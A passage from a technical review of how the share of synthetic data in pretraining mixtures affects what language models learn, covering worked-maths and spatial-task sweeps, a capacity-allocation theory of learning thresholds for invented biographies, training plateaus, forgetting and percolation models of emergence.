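| 20% | 7 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 11 | 1.674 |
| 40% | 14 | 1.689 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 60% | 22 | 1.817 |
| 70% | 25 | 2.035 |
| 80% | 29 | 2.148 |
| 90% | 32 | 2.402 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

The loss falls to a minimum near 20% and then rises, with no flat stretch at the start. A loss of 1.785 corresponds to an average probability of about 17% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.608 corresponds to about 20%.

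This looks quite unlike the slope problems, where Gu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed low and then climbed, but the two results are compatible. About 97% of the fall in loss comes in the first step of the sweep, from 0 to 10%. That step spans a billion tokens, so the sweep would miss a threshold at 1%. In Chan and colleagues' country comparisons, the correct method was absent at a share of 0.01% and present at 1%, and both shares would fall within that first step. The sweep would also miss a threshold in accuracy, because it measured only loss.

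The abrupt change is at the other end, where going from 90% to 100% more than triples the loss. This step adds only about four more passes over the worked problems, so the more likely cause is removing the last ordinary mathematical text. In the pure MathLake run, loss on the training data fell to 0.2 while loss on GSM8K kept rising, which means the model was memorising its training set.

### Space, with counting and graphs for comparison

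Synthetic spatial problems are older than today's language models. The bAbI questions date from 2015, and StepGame, which has chains of up to ten spatial relations, dates from 2022. Both are mainly benchmarks for comparing models on problems of different lengths.

*Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing problem families under one design, covering counting, graphs and space. In a counting problem, the model must count the whole numbers in a range that meet several conditions. In a graph problem, it gets a list of points and connections and must find, for example, the largest set of points with no connections between them. In a spatial problem, particles move and turn on a grid, and the model must work out where one is or which way it faces, sometimes relative to another.

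Bauer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 100, 200 or 500 problems, which were either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard. They always tested on all three difficulty levels. Each model was trained and tested within a single family, so this table lists the number of training problems, and there is no mixture share.

| Type of training problem | No training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
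|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Space, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Space, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

Spatial accuracy roughly doubles with the first 100 problems and then levels off. With 200 test questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so most of the differences between 100, 200 and 500 problems are too small to interpret. Graph accuracy hardly changes. Counting accuracy falls by 9 points with 100 easy problems, then rises as more are added. With mixed problems, it rises from the start and later declines.

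The details of the runs suggest more mundane explanations for the differences between tasks than a low threshold for space, a high one for graphs and one in between for counting. In the graph runs, the checking program could not extract a result from between 59% and 73% of the model's answers, mostly because the model reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Adding more problems to the training data can't fix that. The drop in counting coincided with a breakdown in training, when the gradient, which the training procedure uses to compute each parameter update, spiked to more than 850 times its usual size.

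Bauer and colleagues suggest a minimum of between 100 and 200 easy problems for stable training. Each condition had only one run, however, and 100 mixed problems caused no breakdown. The late decline in mixed counting probably reflects the fixed number of training steps, since each problem gets less practice in a larger set. (The paper's text gives accuracies for the mixed counting runs that are about five to seven points higher than its table, but with the same decline.)

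None of these curves starts at chance. Just under half of the spatial questions ask about orientation. If each of those has four possible answers and the rest can't be guessed, guessing would score about 12%. Before the experiment's training, Qwen3-4B scored 26%, so it may already have passed any threshold for spatial reasoning.

SynLogic hints at how much spatial tasks can differ from one another. Its 7B model made some progress on a basic spatial task but none on a version with hierarchical relationships. It also stayed at zero on counting objects.

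### What may make the families differ

None of these studies tested why one family would need more data than another. Three properties of the tasks could matter, and each would change the shape of a curve differently.

Natural text may already teach part of the task. Suppose a model learns a task only once a fraction d of its training tokens give practice on it, and a fraction f of natural text already does. If synthetic data makes up a share r of the mixture, the total share of practice is r + (1 − r)f, which reaches d at a threshold of r = (d − f)/(1 − f). If d is 1% and natural text provides no practice, the threshold is 1%. If natural text provides 0.9%, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and if it provides more than 1%, there is no threshold. This assumes that natural and synthetic practice are equally useful, which is rarely true, but it shows how two equally hard tasks could have very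 different curves.

The grammar results fit this only in part. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained on 10 billion tokens of web text with no synthetic data, accuracy on "only" rose from 20.9% to 57.8%, so a model can learn it slowly from natural text. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 63.8%, still less than the small model scored with 3,000 targeted sentences. Accuracy on "It's herself that Mary admired" didn't rise at all with 10 billion tokens of web text, yet 30 synthetic sentences were enough to teach it. The amount of training needed must therefore also differ a lot between constructions. With the same model, corpus and procedure, the synthetic share that made a clear difference was at most 0.01% for one construction and more than 0.1% for another.

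The number of separate rules also affects the curve, in a way that depends on how the test combines them. If each question needs only one of many rules, average accuracy can rise smoothly, as it could for a mix of common and rare facts. GSM8K and SynLogic are both broad enough for this. If every question needs several rules at once, accuracy rises later and more steeply, like exact-match accuracy on answers several tokens long. The consistency problems with nurses and singers are closer to this case, since they combine quantifiers, negation and addition.

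Finally, a high chance level hides early progress. A model that can solve 10% of problems and guesses on the rest scores 10% if the answers are impossible to guess, 40% if there are three options and 55% if there are two. On a test with 200 questions, 55% is hard to tell from luck, while 10% is clearly above an expected score of zero. The same improvement would therefore seem to begin at a larger share of synthetic data in a yes-or-no logic task than in a counting task. Researchers could correct for this by reporting (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). On that scale, the three Flan-T5 models score about 17%, 44% and 79%. The correction doesn't work for tests like the one on "only", where the model starts out with a bias toward the wrong answer.

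### When the share is too large

Small amounts of targeted text seem fairly safe. In the grammar study, a 1% share of targeted text left the average over all 67 tests about the same or slightly better, though results on individual tests changed. On a test of phrases such as "at most", accuracy fell from 96% to between 83% and 93% in all nine targeted models, but it also fell to 92% with untargeted synthetic text.

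Two studies found similar best shares. In one, the loss on GSM8K was lowest at 20% worked problems and returned to its starting level by about 50%. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports that 30% model-written text worked best when added to a small corpus. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the best share depends on how much unique data each source has. With several billion tokens of worked problems instead of 277 million, the loss might have started rising at a higher share.

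In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models on synthetic problems and answers that the models had generated, without removing wrong ones. With a 6.9B model, accuracy on GSM8K was 24.1% with no synthetic data, 22.8% at a share of 20%, 19.3% at 30% and 14.2% at 50%. Reading comprehension fell less, from 68.2% to 60.3% at a share of 50%. A model that solves about a quarter of GSM8K problems probably writes many wrong solutions, so these results are mainly evidence about training on errors, which a template generator with a correct solver avoids.

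Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe and that damage accelerates beyond 30%. However, their paper gives two accuracies for the 6.9B model at 30% after one round of training, 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another. The second is barely below the starting accuracy. This discrepancy doesn't affect the decline at 50%, but it makes the location of the supposed turning point uncertain.

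## Limited capacity as a cause of thresholds

Gu and colleagues attribute the flat stretch at low shares to the model's limited storage, which biographies and web text have to share. A model that minimises its total loss should store nothing about the biographies until a bit of storage used for them lowers the loss more than a bit used for the web text.

### How much a model can store

The argument builds on Allen-Zhu and Li's finding in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that storage grows linearly with model size, at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate a 7B model can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on this result and a later estimate of 3.6 for GPT-style models.

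The size of a fact in bits depends on how many values it could have taken. The biography generator chooses among 33,600 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, which comes to about 15.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 = 45.6 bits per person. The 320,000 biographies therefore contain about 14.6 million bits. A 70M-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 140 million bits, nearly ten times as much, yet at a biography share of 0.2 it learned essentially none of the biographies. Since the model had enough capacity for them, the explanation has to be that web text was a better use of that capacity.

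### Dividing capacity between facts and web text

Let M be the model's capacity in bits and m the part that goes to the facts, which leaves M − m for the web text. The facts contain H bits in total.

Suppose a fact has 256 equally likely values, so it contains 8 bits. A model that knows nothing about it pays a penalty of 8 bits whenever the fact comes up, and each bit of capacity spent on it removes one bit of that penalty. If each fact comes up at a fraction p of the positions in the fact dataset, one bit of capacity lowers the average loss on that dataset by p. The loss on the facts is then

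C₁ + p(H − m), for m up to H,

where C₁ is the loss that remains once the model has stored everything.

Web text has no such natural end. Larger models keep getting better at it, with diminishing returns, and the loss roughly follows a power law:

C₂ + A(M − m)^(−α).

A and α are constants fitted to data, and α is between 0 and 1. With a share r of facts in the mixture, the total loss is

r[C₁ + p(H − m)] + (1 − r)[C₂ + A(M − m)^(−α)].

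Moving one bit of capacity from web text to facts saves rp. It costs (1 − r)Aα(M − m)^(−α−1), the slope of the web term. These two quantities are the marginal values of capacity in the two parts of the mixture. When m is zero, the move pays off only if

r/(1 − r) > Aα / (p·M^(α+1)).

Below that point, each bit of capacity is more useful for the web text, so the model uses none for the facts, however long it trains. The left side is the odds of the share, so a share of 0.25 has odds of 1/3.

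Without web text, all of the model's capacity is available for the facts, and the loss on them falls linearly as capacity grows. Gu and colleagues also prove this, and it agrees with the linear growth that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

### The ramp above the threshold

Just past the threshold, the model begins to shift capacity from the web text to the facts. As the web text loses capacity, an additional bit for it becomes more valuable, so the shift stops where the marginal value of a bit is the same for both. Raising r further shifts more capacity. The model has stored all the facts when the web text is down to M − H bits, which happens at odds of Aα / (p·(M − H)^(α+1)).

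For example, suppose the threshold share is 0.25, the facts fill 30% of the model's capacity (H = 0.3M), and α is 0.283, the value that Gu and colleagues fitted for FineWeb-Edu. Between the threshold and complete learning, the odds must rise by a factor of (1/0.7)^1.283, or about 1.58, from 0.333 to 0.527. The model therefore stores all the facts once the share reaches about 0.345. It stores 13% of them at a share of 0.26, 38% at 0.28, 59% at 0.30 and 79% at 0.32.

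This curve has a kink at 0.25 and then rises steeply. Gu and colleagues write that the best division of capacity can change discontinuously, but the division changes continuously if web loss follows a power law. A jump would require a range over which the marginal value of web text stays constant.

The measured curve is much less steep than the theory predicts. At 2 bits per parameter, the 320,000 biographies take up only about 10% of the 70M model's capacity, so learning that began at 0.25 should be complete by about 0.28. But the model's accuracy was 7.3% at 0.30 and 58.1% at 0.45. The theory describes a fully trained model, and 32 billion tokens may not be enough to fully train this one.

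The main theorem is about changing model size while the mixture stays fixed. For a small model, the next bit of web text is worth more than a bit of facts. As the model grows, the marginal value of web text falls until it equals that of the facts. Up to this size, an ideal learner does no better on the facts than a model that has learned nothing about them. Once its capacity exceeds that size by H bits, it has learned them all. If web loss follows a power law, every bit of capacity added between these two sizes goes to the facts. For the 320,000 biographies, going from learning none of the facts to learning all of them would take about 7 million extra parameters, which would look like a vertical step in a plot running from 14M to 410M parameters.

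For small shares, where r and r/(1 − r) are almost equal, the same condition gives three power laws:

- The threshold share is proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)).
- The threshold model size is proportional to (1/(rp))^(1/(α+1)).
- The threshold frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture, rp, is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

With α = 0.283, doubling a model's capacity divides the minimum frequency for learning a fact by about 2.4. Halving the share multiplies the required capacity by about 1.7.

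### Skills that are useless until complete

A model that learns half of a set of facts gets half the benefit of learning them all. Learning a procedure may be different, since a model that has learned three of the four steps of a calculation may still get every answer wrong. Gu and colleagues do not treat this case, but their set-up extends to it easily.

Suppose a skill needs H bits and lowers the loss on its own dataset by G, but only once all H bits are in place. Spending part of H is then pure waste, so there are only two sensible choices, all or nothing. The model should learn the skill only if

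rG > (1 − r)·A·[(M − H)^(−α) − M^(−α)].

The left side is the gain, and the right side is the web loss that the skill displaces. When r passes the point where they are equal, the best allocation jumps from 0 to H, and accuracy jumps from chance to its full value. With the numbers from the example above and the same total gain as the facts (G = pH), this happens at a share of about 0.294, where the model in the earlier example has stored just over half of its facts.

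A single model with a hard capacity limit still shows a sudden jump, although one part of the original theory seems to rule this out. Gu and colleagues prove that the best achievable loss is always a convex function of capacity, using a learner that stores everything with probability q and nothing otherwise. On average it uses qH bits and gets a fraction q of the gain, so average loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows, even for an all-or-nothing skill. But each training run ends with either the whole skill or none of it, and the successful runs use more capacity than the average, which a model of fixed size may not have. Averaging over several seeds could still blur the jump, as Dong's runs near the critical concentration suggest.

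### Tests of the power law

To test the predicted exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of 100 and made some groups much more common than others. They mixed these with FineWeb-Edu so that biographies made up 1% of the mixture, then trained models of several sizes. For each model, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the most common group with accuracy below 80%.

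The threshold frequency fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, compared with a predicted α + 1 = 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times rarer, while the predicted exponent gives 19 times. This is reasonably close, but the test is not very demanding, because simply assuming that a model ten times as large can learn facts ten times rarer (an exponent of 1) misses the measurement by about as much.

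The larger share sweeps also test the theory, which can correct for the different numbers of biographies used for different models. The 70M model's threshold was about 0.27 with 320,000 biographies. With 1.28 million biographies, p is a quarter as large, and a 410M model has 5.9 times the capacity. The theory therefore predicts a threshold of about 0.13 for the 410M model, but the model's accuracy was still at chance at a share of 0.3. At 0.2, it stayed near zero even with four times as much training. The 32-billion-token sweeps imply an exponent below 0.8. Model size evidently helped less here than in the experiment with common and rare groups, and the theory doesn't explain why.

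For real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata. Because it is hard to count how often each fact appears in a training corpus, they used monthly views of the related Wikipedia page as a proxy. They then found the popularity above which a model answers at least 60% of questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power law of model size, with a different slope in each family. A fit to 30 models predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models well.

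The fit is loose, however. When the researchers ran it in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Any theory in which larger models remember rarer facts would also predict a falling line. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports that pattern directly. Accuracy on facts with fewer than 1,000 occurrences rose consistently with model size, while on more common facts some small models did as well as medium ones.

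A threshold frequency can at best describe an average over similar facts, because no strict cut-off holds for individual facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model could answer questions about as training went on. Between checkpoints, the model learned some facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

### Keeping fewer facts and writing them more compactly

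The theory suggests that a developer who can't raise the share should repeat each fact more often within it. Raising the share to 0.3 lowered the 410M model's average score on five standard tests from 57.4% to 55.3%, and the model had still memorized none of the 1.28 million biographies.

Removing some of the biographies raises p for the rest. With half as many, each appears twice as often and the threshold share is about half as high. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410M model at a share of 0.2. The exposure counts in the table assume 100 tokens per biography. The last column assumes that the reported accuracy covers all 1.28 million people, which seems likely because accuracy never exceeds the fraction kept.

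| Biographies kept | Exposures each | Accuracy | Accuracy among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 (25%) | about 200 | 23.5% | 94% |
| 640,000 (50%) | about 100 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 720,000 (56.25%) | about 89 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 800,000 (62.5%) | about 80 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,280,000 (100%) | about 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Keeping 56% of the biographies (720,000) gave the best result, but keeping 62.5% (800,000), an increase of only 11%, removed nearly all of the benefit. The theory predicts a change this abrupt, because even 720,000 biographies take up only about 4% of a 410M model's capacity, so the ramp should be correspondingly short. If the threshold at a share of 0.2 is between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies, the theory also predicts that the threshold in the share sweep, which used all 1.28 million, should be at a share between 0.29 and 0.31. Accuracy in that sweep was at chance at 0.3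 and about 80% at 0.4.

The number of exposures alone can't explain the collapse, since 89 were enough with 720,000 biographies, but about 200 were not enough in the longer training run with all 1.28 million.

The loss on web text fits the theory less well. It should rise when capacity moves to biographies, and it was higher in the three successful runs (2.686 to 2.688) than in the run with all the biographies (2.668). But it was also 2.688 in the run with 800,000 biographies, even though that run had learned almost nothing. At least some of the rise must therefore have another cause, such as the extra repetition of a smaller dataset.

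Subsampling also worked in continued training. A 1B model reached 0.4% accuracy on 2.56 million biographies at a share of 0.2, and 32.9% after the researchers discarded half of the biographies. For a more realistic test, they collected the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410M Pythia model on them at a share of 0.1. Discarding the texts about half of the people increased the number of facts learned fourfold.

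The other remedy keeps everyone but adds a short version of each biography, containing only name, birth date and occupation. The total share stays at 0.1, so the full paragraphs appear less often, but the key facts appear more often because each takes so few tokens. Adding short versions equal to 10% of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of the facts and quadrupled the number learned. Adding 30% roughly tripled the frequency and multiplied the number learned by 20. The test asked only for birth dates, which the short versions always include, so these figures don't measure how much the model learned of the rest of each biography.

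Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, also recommend training on fewer facts. They found that when the facts contain more information than a model can hold, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is larger when some facts are much more common than others. Their method uses the training loss to limit the number of facts and even out how often they appear.

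*The Cost of Compression* (2026) describes a similar overload in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Qwen3-8B made-up facts through an adapter, a small set of added parameters of adjustable size. As the number of facts grew, errors rose until the model was close to guessing among ten options. Larger adapters could learn more facts before this happened. Both results conflict with the assumption of an ideal learner, which would keep as many facts as fit and ignore the rest.

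### Whether a small rule can run short of capacity

The theory is about facts, which take up capacity in proportion to their number. A rule such as "subtract, then divide" covers millions of problems with a fixed amount of capacity, which can be tiny. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a five-parameter transformer to add two 10-digit numbers. The transformer was correct on all 10,010 test additions. But the agent worked out this design directly, and ordinary training may well find a larger solution.

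The biography threshold gives a rough estimate of how much one bit of capacity reduces the model's total loss. In the 70M model's runs of 32 billion tokens, biographies became worth learning at a share of about 0.27, where each fact appears about 270 times. At that share, a bit of capacity used to store a fact reduces the loss by about 270 bits over the run, so a bit used for web text must reduce it by about as much. At a share of 0.4 for the modified maths corpus, the model saw about 3.5 million slope problems. If knowing how to solve them reduces the loss by 10 bits per problem, the total reduction is 35 million bits, enough to justify using roughly 130,000 bits of capacity.

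A compact procedure should fit easily within the model's capacity, but a memorised table of quotients might not. The table would need an answer for each of the 39,402 possible pairs of differences, which at 10 bits per answer comes to almost 400,000 bits. If the model handled plus and minus signs separately, the table would shrink to about 100,000 bits, close to the limit. Limited capacity could therefore cause a threshold in the slope task if training leads to a large table, but probably not if it finds a short rule.

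The same calculation gives a different answer for finding the largest of 30 numbers. The training answers go through the list, comparing two numbers at a time and writing down the larger, which also makes it less likely that the model merely looked for 99, 98 and 97. About 3,500 examples contain some 100,000 comparisons. Even if each comparison saved a full bit, together they would justify using fewer than 400 bits of capacity, but storing an arbitrary order of 100 numbers takes about 525. These examples alone would not justify learning the ordering, so the model must have learned it from other text.

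That breaks another assumption of the theory, that the two parts of the mixture share no information. This assumption is reasonable for data about invented people but will usually be false for reasoning tasks, where any overlap lowers the threshold.

Learning rules takes up capacity that a model could use to memorize facts, at least when there are thousands of rules. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on facts about made-up entities, together with conclusions that follow from them by rules. (If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother.) They used 16, 256 or 6,400 rules and kept the numbers of facts and conclusions the same. To measure memory for the facts, they set a probability cut-off low enough to accept every true statement, then counted how many false ones also passed. At the same model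 size, more false statements passed when there were more rules. Larger models let fewer through.

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning takes far more parameters per bit than recall. Its models had to infer missing links in a network of facts without writing out any steps. The model size required grew in proportion to a measure of the network's complexity, and models handled at most about 0.008 bits of that complexity per parameter. This is 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter for stored facts, although the two kinds of bits measure different things. At that rate, a 70M-parameter model could handle at most about 560,000 bits. If the slope task or a logic puzzle also takes this many parameters per bit, a small model could lack the capacity for a rule that can be written in one line.

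Training can also leave a model's limited capacity badly allocated. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), small models learned to answer questions that combine two facts, such as who the mother of someone's boss is. In one version, the training rewarded memorising these combined answers at the expense of the single facts, and the models never learned to answer new combinations. The paper's explanation is that memorised answers had filled the models' capacity. To learn the general method, a model would first have to learn the single facts, which would make it worse at the answers it already knew. An ideal learner would accept getting temporarily worse, but ordinary training reduces loss step by step and can get stuck.

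### Other explanations for the same pattern

Several theories predict that language models learn common patterns first. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treat a language model as a program for compressing text and derive that it learns grammar first, then facts in order of frequency. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that random facts get only the capacity left over from more structured knowledge. They cite an experiment by Pan's group in which a 253M-parameter model reached about 40% accuracy on invented people who appeared four times in training, whereas Gu and colleagues' 70M-parameter model was still at chance after 200 exposures.

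*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) attributes the threshold to interference between memories. A model has far more facts to represent than internal dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. The model recalls a fact correctly when that fact's signal exceeds the noise from the others. The signal grows with the fact's frequency, and the noise is weaker in larger models. The researchers asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. A smooth S-shaped function of model size and topic frequency accounted for 60% of the variation in quality across all the models, and for 74–94% within single model families.

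The smooth average could be made up of separate thresholds for single facts, as in a real encyclopedia. The noise account also implies that the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size. In its simplest version the exponent is 0.5, well below the 1.152 that Gu and colleagues measured, but Smith and colleagues do not fix the underlying exponents, so other values could reproduce the measurement.

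Forgetting is a stronger rival explanation. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang and colleagues prove that, for their miniature tasks, the best network keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and strength, as many as its width allows. This ranking is essentially the same as ranking by marginal value. Training could produce this selection through the forgetting they observed in narrow networks.

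The language-model experiments allow a direct comparison of the two ideas. The two inserted tasks were comparing pairs of tokens by a hidden order and adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. In the 20M model, updates from ordinary text overlapped noticeably with the direction the comparison task needed, and the amount of overlap varied widely between batches. In the 1B model, the overlap was almost zero on average.

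They also repeated their burst experiment with the comparison task. Some models saw one example in every batch, and others saw 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the task. The capacity theory cannot explain this effect, since r, p and M are identical in all these runs. It can predict which facts a fully trained model should keep, but a model also has to retain what it has learned until the next example.

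## Limited training time as a cause of thresholds

A model's accuracy on a task can stay at chance for thousands of training steps before it starts to rise. If every run in a sweep over the synthetic share has the same length, this plateau produces a threshold share. Runs with little synthetic data end during the plateau, while runs with more get past it. All of the models might have learned the task with longer training.

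### How a delay becomes a threshold

Suppose a model leaves the plateau after N examples of ℓ tokens each. A run of T tokens with a synthetic share r contains rT/ℓ examples, so accuracy rises only if

r > Nℓ/T.

With N = 300,000 and ℓ = 40, the model needs 12 million tokens of practice. The threshold share halves each time the length of the run doubles, from 1.2% at one billion tokens to 0.6% at two billion and 0.3% at four billion.

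The share curve also gets its shape from the training curve. If accuracy rises from chance to nearly 100% between the 300,000th and the 450,000th example, the same rise will appear between shares of 1.2% and 1.8% in the one-billion-token sweep.

For invented biographies, N is the number of times each person has to appear. The 70M model's threshold of about 0.27 in 32-billion-token runs corresponds to about 270 appearances. If the threshold depended only on the number of appearances, it would fall to about 0.13 in a run of 64 billion tokens and to less than 0.02 in a run of 512 billion. Gu and colleagues trained the model for 512 billion tokens at a share of 0.2, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

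### Why longer runs failed at low shares

The calculation assumes that equal numbers of exposures give equal accuracy, no matter how much web text comes between them. The 70M model's results with 320,000 biographies contradict this assumption.

| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
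| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

Gu and colleagues trained 70M-parameter models at shares (r) from 0.2 to 0.8 and recorded how many steps each needed to reach a given accuracy. As the share fell, the number of steps grew linearly with 1/r until the share reached 0.4, then grew much faster. For shares of 0.3 and above, the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy closely fitted an exponential curve proportional to e^(1.51/r).

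On that curve, lowering the share from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies the required steps by 3.5, whereas the simple calculation gives 1.33. At a share of 0.25, the model needed more than twice as many steps as even the exponential curve predicts. Compared with a share of 0.4, it needed more than 19 times as many steps and more than 12 times as many exposures.

The simple calculation is also wrong at high shares, though by less. A straight line against 1/r doesn't have to pass through zero, so the steps need not be proportional to 1/r. Between shares of 0.8 and 0.4, the fitted curve rises by a factor of six to seven, while proportionality would give a factor of two. The first two rows of the table are consistent with this, because the same 400 exposures gave more than twice the accuracy at 0.8.

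Limited capacity would explain why extra training doesn't help. It would also explain why training time grows steeply, if learning slows as the share approaches the point where the facts are barely worth storing.

Forgetting could produce the same pattern. The 320,000 biographies contain about 32 million tokens, so each person appears on average once every 40 million training tokens at a share of 0.8, every 80 million at 0.4 and every 160 million at 0.2. In an illustrative toy example, each appearance strengthens the model's memory of a person by one unit, and half of any memory fades over 100 million tokens. The strength just after each appearance then levels off at about 4.1 units at a share of 0.8, 2.3 at 0.4 and 1.5 at 0.2. If recall requires two units, the model trained at 0.2 never recalls the person, however long it trains. This example is too simple to explain why learning takes hundreds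 of exposures at 0.4, but it shows how a low share could fail permanently.

There is good evidence that models forget synthetic data during ordinary training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that models trained first on synthetic patterns, such as nested brackets, got worse at them after switching to web text. When synthetic data instead made up 5% of every batch, performance on it improved throughout the run, so that share was enough to outpace forgetting. It may not be enough for the biographies, because they contain 1.6 million separate facts, while a few rules generate the patterns.

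Difficulty in starting to learn could explain the threshold by itself, without limited capacity or forgetting. One test would be to train the 70M model at a share of 0.4 until it knows many of the biographies, then lower the share to 0.2. If the model kept the facts, a share of 0.2 would be enough to maintain them but not to start learning them. If it lost them, the problem would be capacity or forgetting.

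### Mechanisms that form before facts can be stored

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, examined what happens inside a model during a plateau. They trained a 44M-parameter transformer only on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, and the researchers reserved some sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't do well by remembering whole sentences.

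The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each attribute value was, which brought its loss down to the lowest level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. The loss then stayed there for a long time. Finally, the model began to link particular people with their attributes, and accuracy rose from near zero.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Each person appears less often in a larger population, so the plateau ended after a roughly constant number of exposures per person, as the simple calculation assumes. A fixed N therefore describes the delay fairly well when the mixture contains no web text.

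Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. To recall someone's birthplace, the model has to combine the parts of the name, look up what it has stored under that name, and pass the relevant item to the position where it predicts the birthplace. Until the last of these connections exists, correcting a wrong prediction mostly changes how the model handles irrelevant words rather than the name, so the model is slow to store anything under that name.

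The researchers tested this by training a reference model and saving copies of it during training. They then restarted training from the same initial parameters, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau altogether. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because at that stage the model attends to words like "born in" instead of the name. This is strong evidence that attention causes the delay, since the researchers changed it directly.

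The connections work for everyone in the dataset, so a model can build them from a few people who appear often and then use them for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^(−a), where a = 0 gives everyone the same frequency. The plateau was shortest with a between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and a = 0.7, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. But the model then learns the rarest people slowly. Training on a subset first and on everyone afterwards worked better than a uniform or a fixed uneven distribution, especially for large populations.

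In a run of fixed length, uneven data could therefore lower the threshold share. Ye, Feldman and Talwar instead recommend evening out how often facts appear, but their advice is for models trained on more facts than they can store. The better choice probably depends on whether training time or model capacity is the tighter limit.

Missing connections are unlikely to explain the 70M model's failure after 3,000 exposures. Web text also contains names and facts about people, so the model could start building them from that text. Gu and colleagues' 1B model, which also stayed at chance at a share of 0.2, had already trained on ordinary text for 100,000 steps. Zucchet and colleagues found that plateau length depended more on the data than on model size, whereas model size made a large difference in the mixtures with web text.

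Their experiments do show how easily a model loses stored facts. When they trained a finished model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the new training probably damaged the stored facts themselves. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop.

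### General rules before narrow tasks

A narrow task can also depend on general regularities that the model has to learn first. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied this with an invented language. Its grammar generates sentence patterns, and a second set of rules determines which words can go together. For example, a man can be tall or walk, but a telephone can't walk. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among 10 classes such as humans. The training data pairs an entity with only 15% of the properties valid for its class.

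The model trained on newly generated text at every step. In 80% of the examples it wrote a sentence freely, in 10% it put scrambled words back in order, and in 10% it wrote a sentence containing given words. It learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards its performance on the last two tasks jumped.

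Matching entities with descriptive properties took much longer. Accuracy stayed slightly above chance (10%, with 10 classes) until around 10,000 steps, then climbed to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that a model that only remembered the pairs it had seen could reach 15% on average and 20% at best, so the model must have started to infer new pairs.

They explain this second rise with percolation, a theory from physics about when scattered connections join into a large network. Here, the points in the network are entities and properties, and a line connects an entity to a property if a sentence pairs them. If the training data contains "tall man", "tall lawyer" and "the man walks", a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walks". A model that follows such paths can infer that lawyers walk, even if no sentence says so. If no path leads from "lawyer" to "rings", the model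 has no basis for inferring that lawyers ring.

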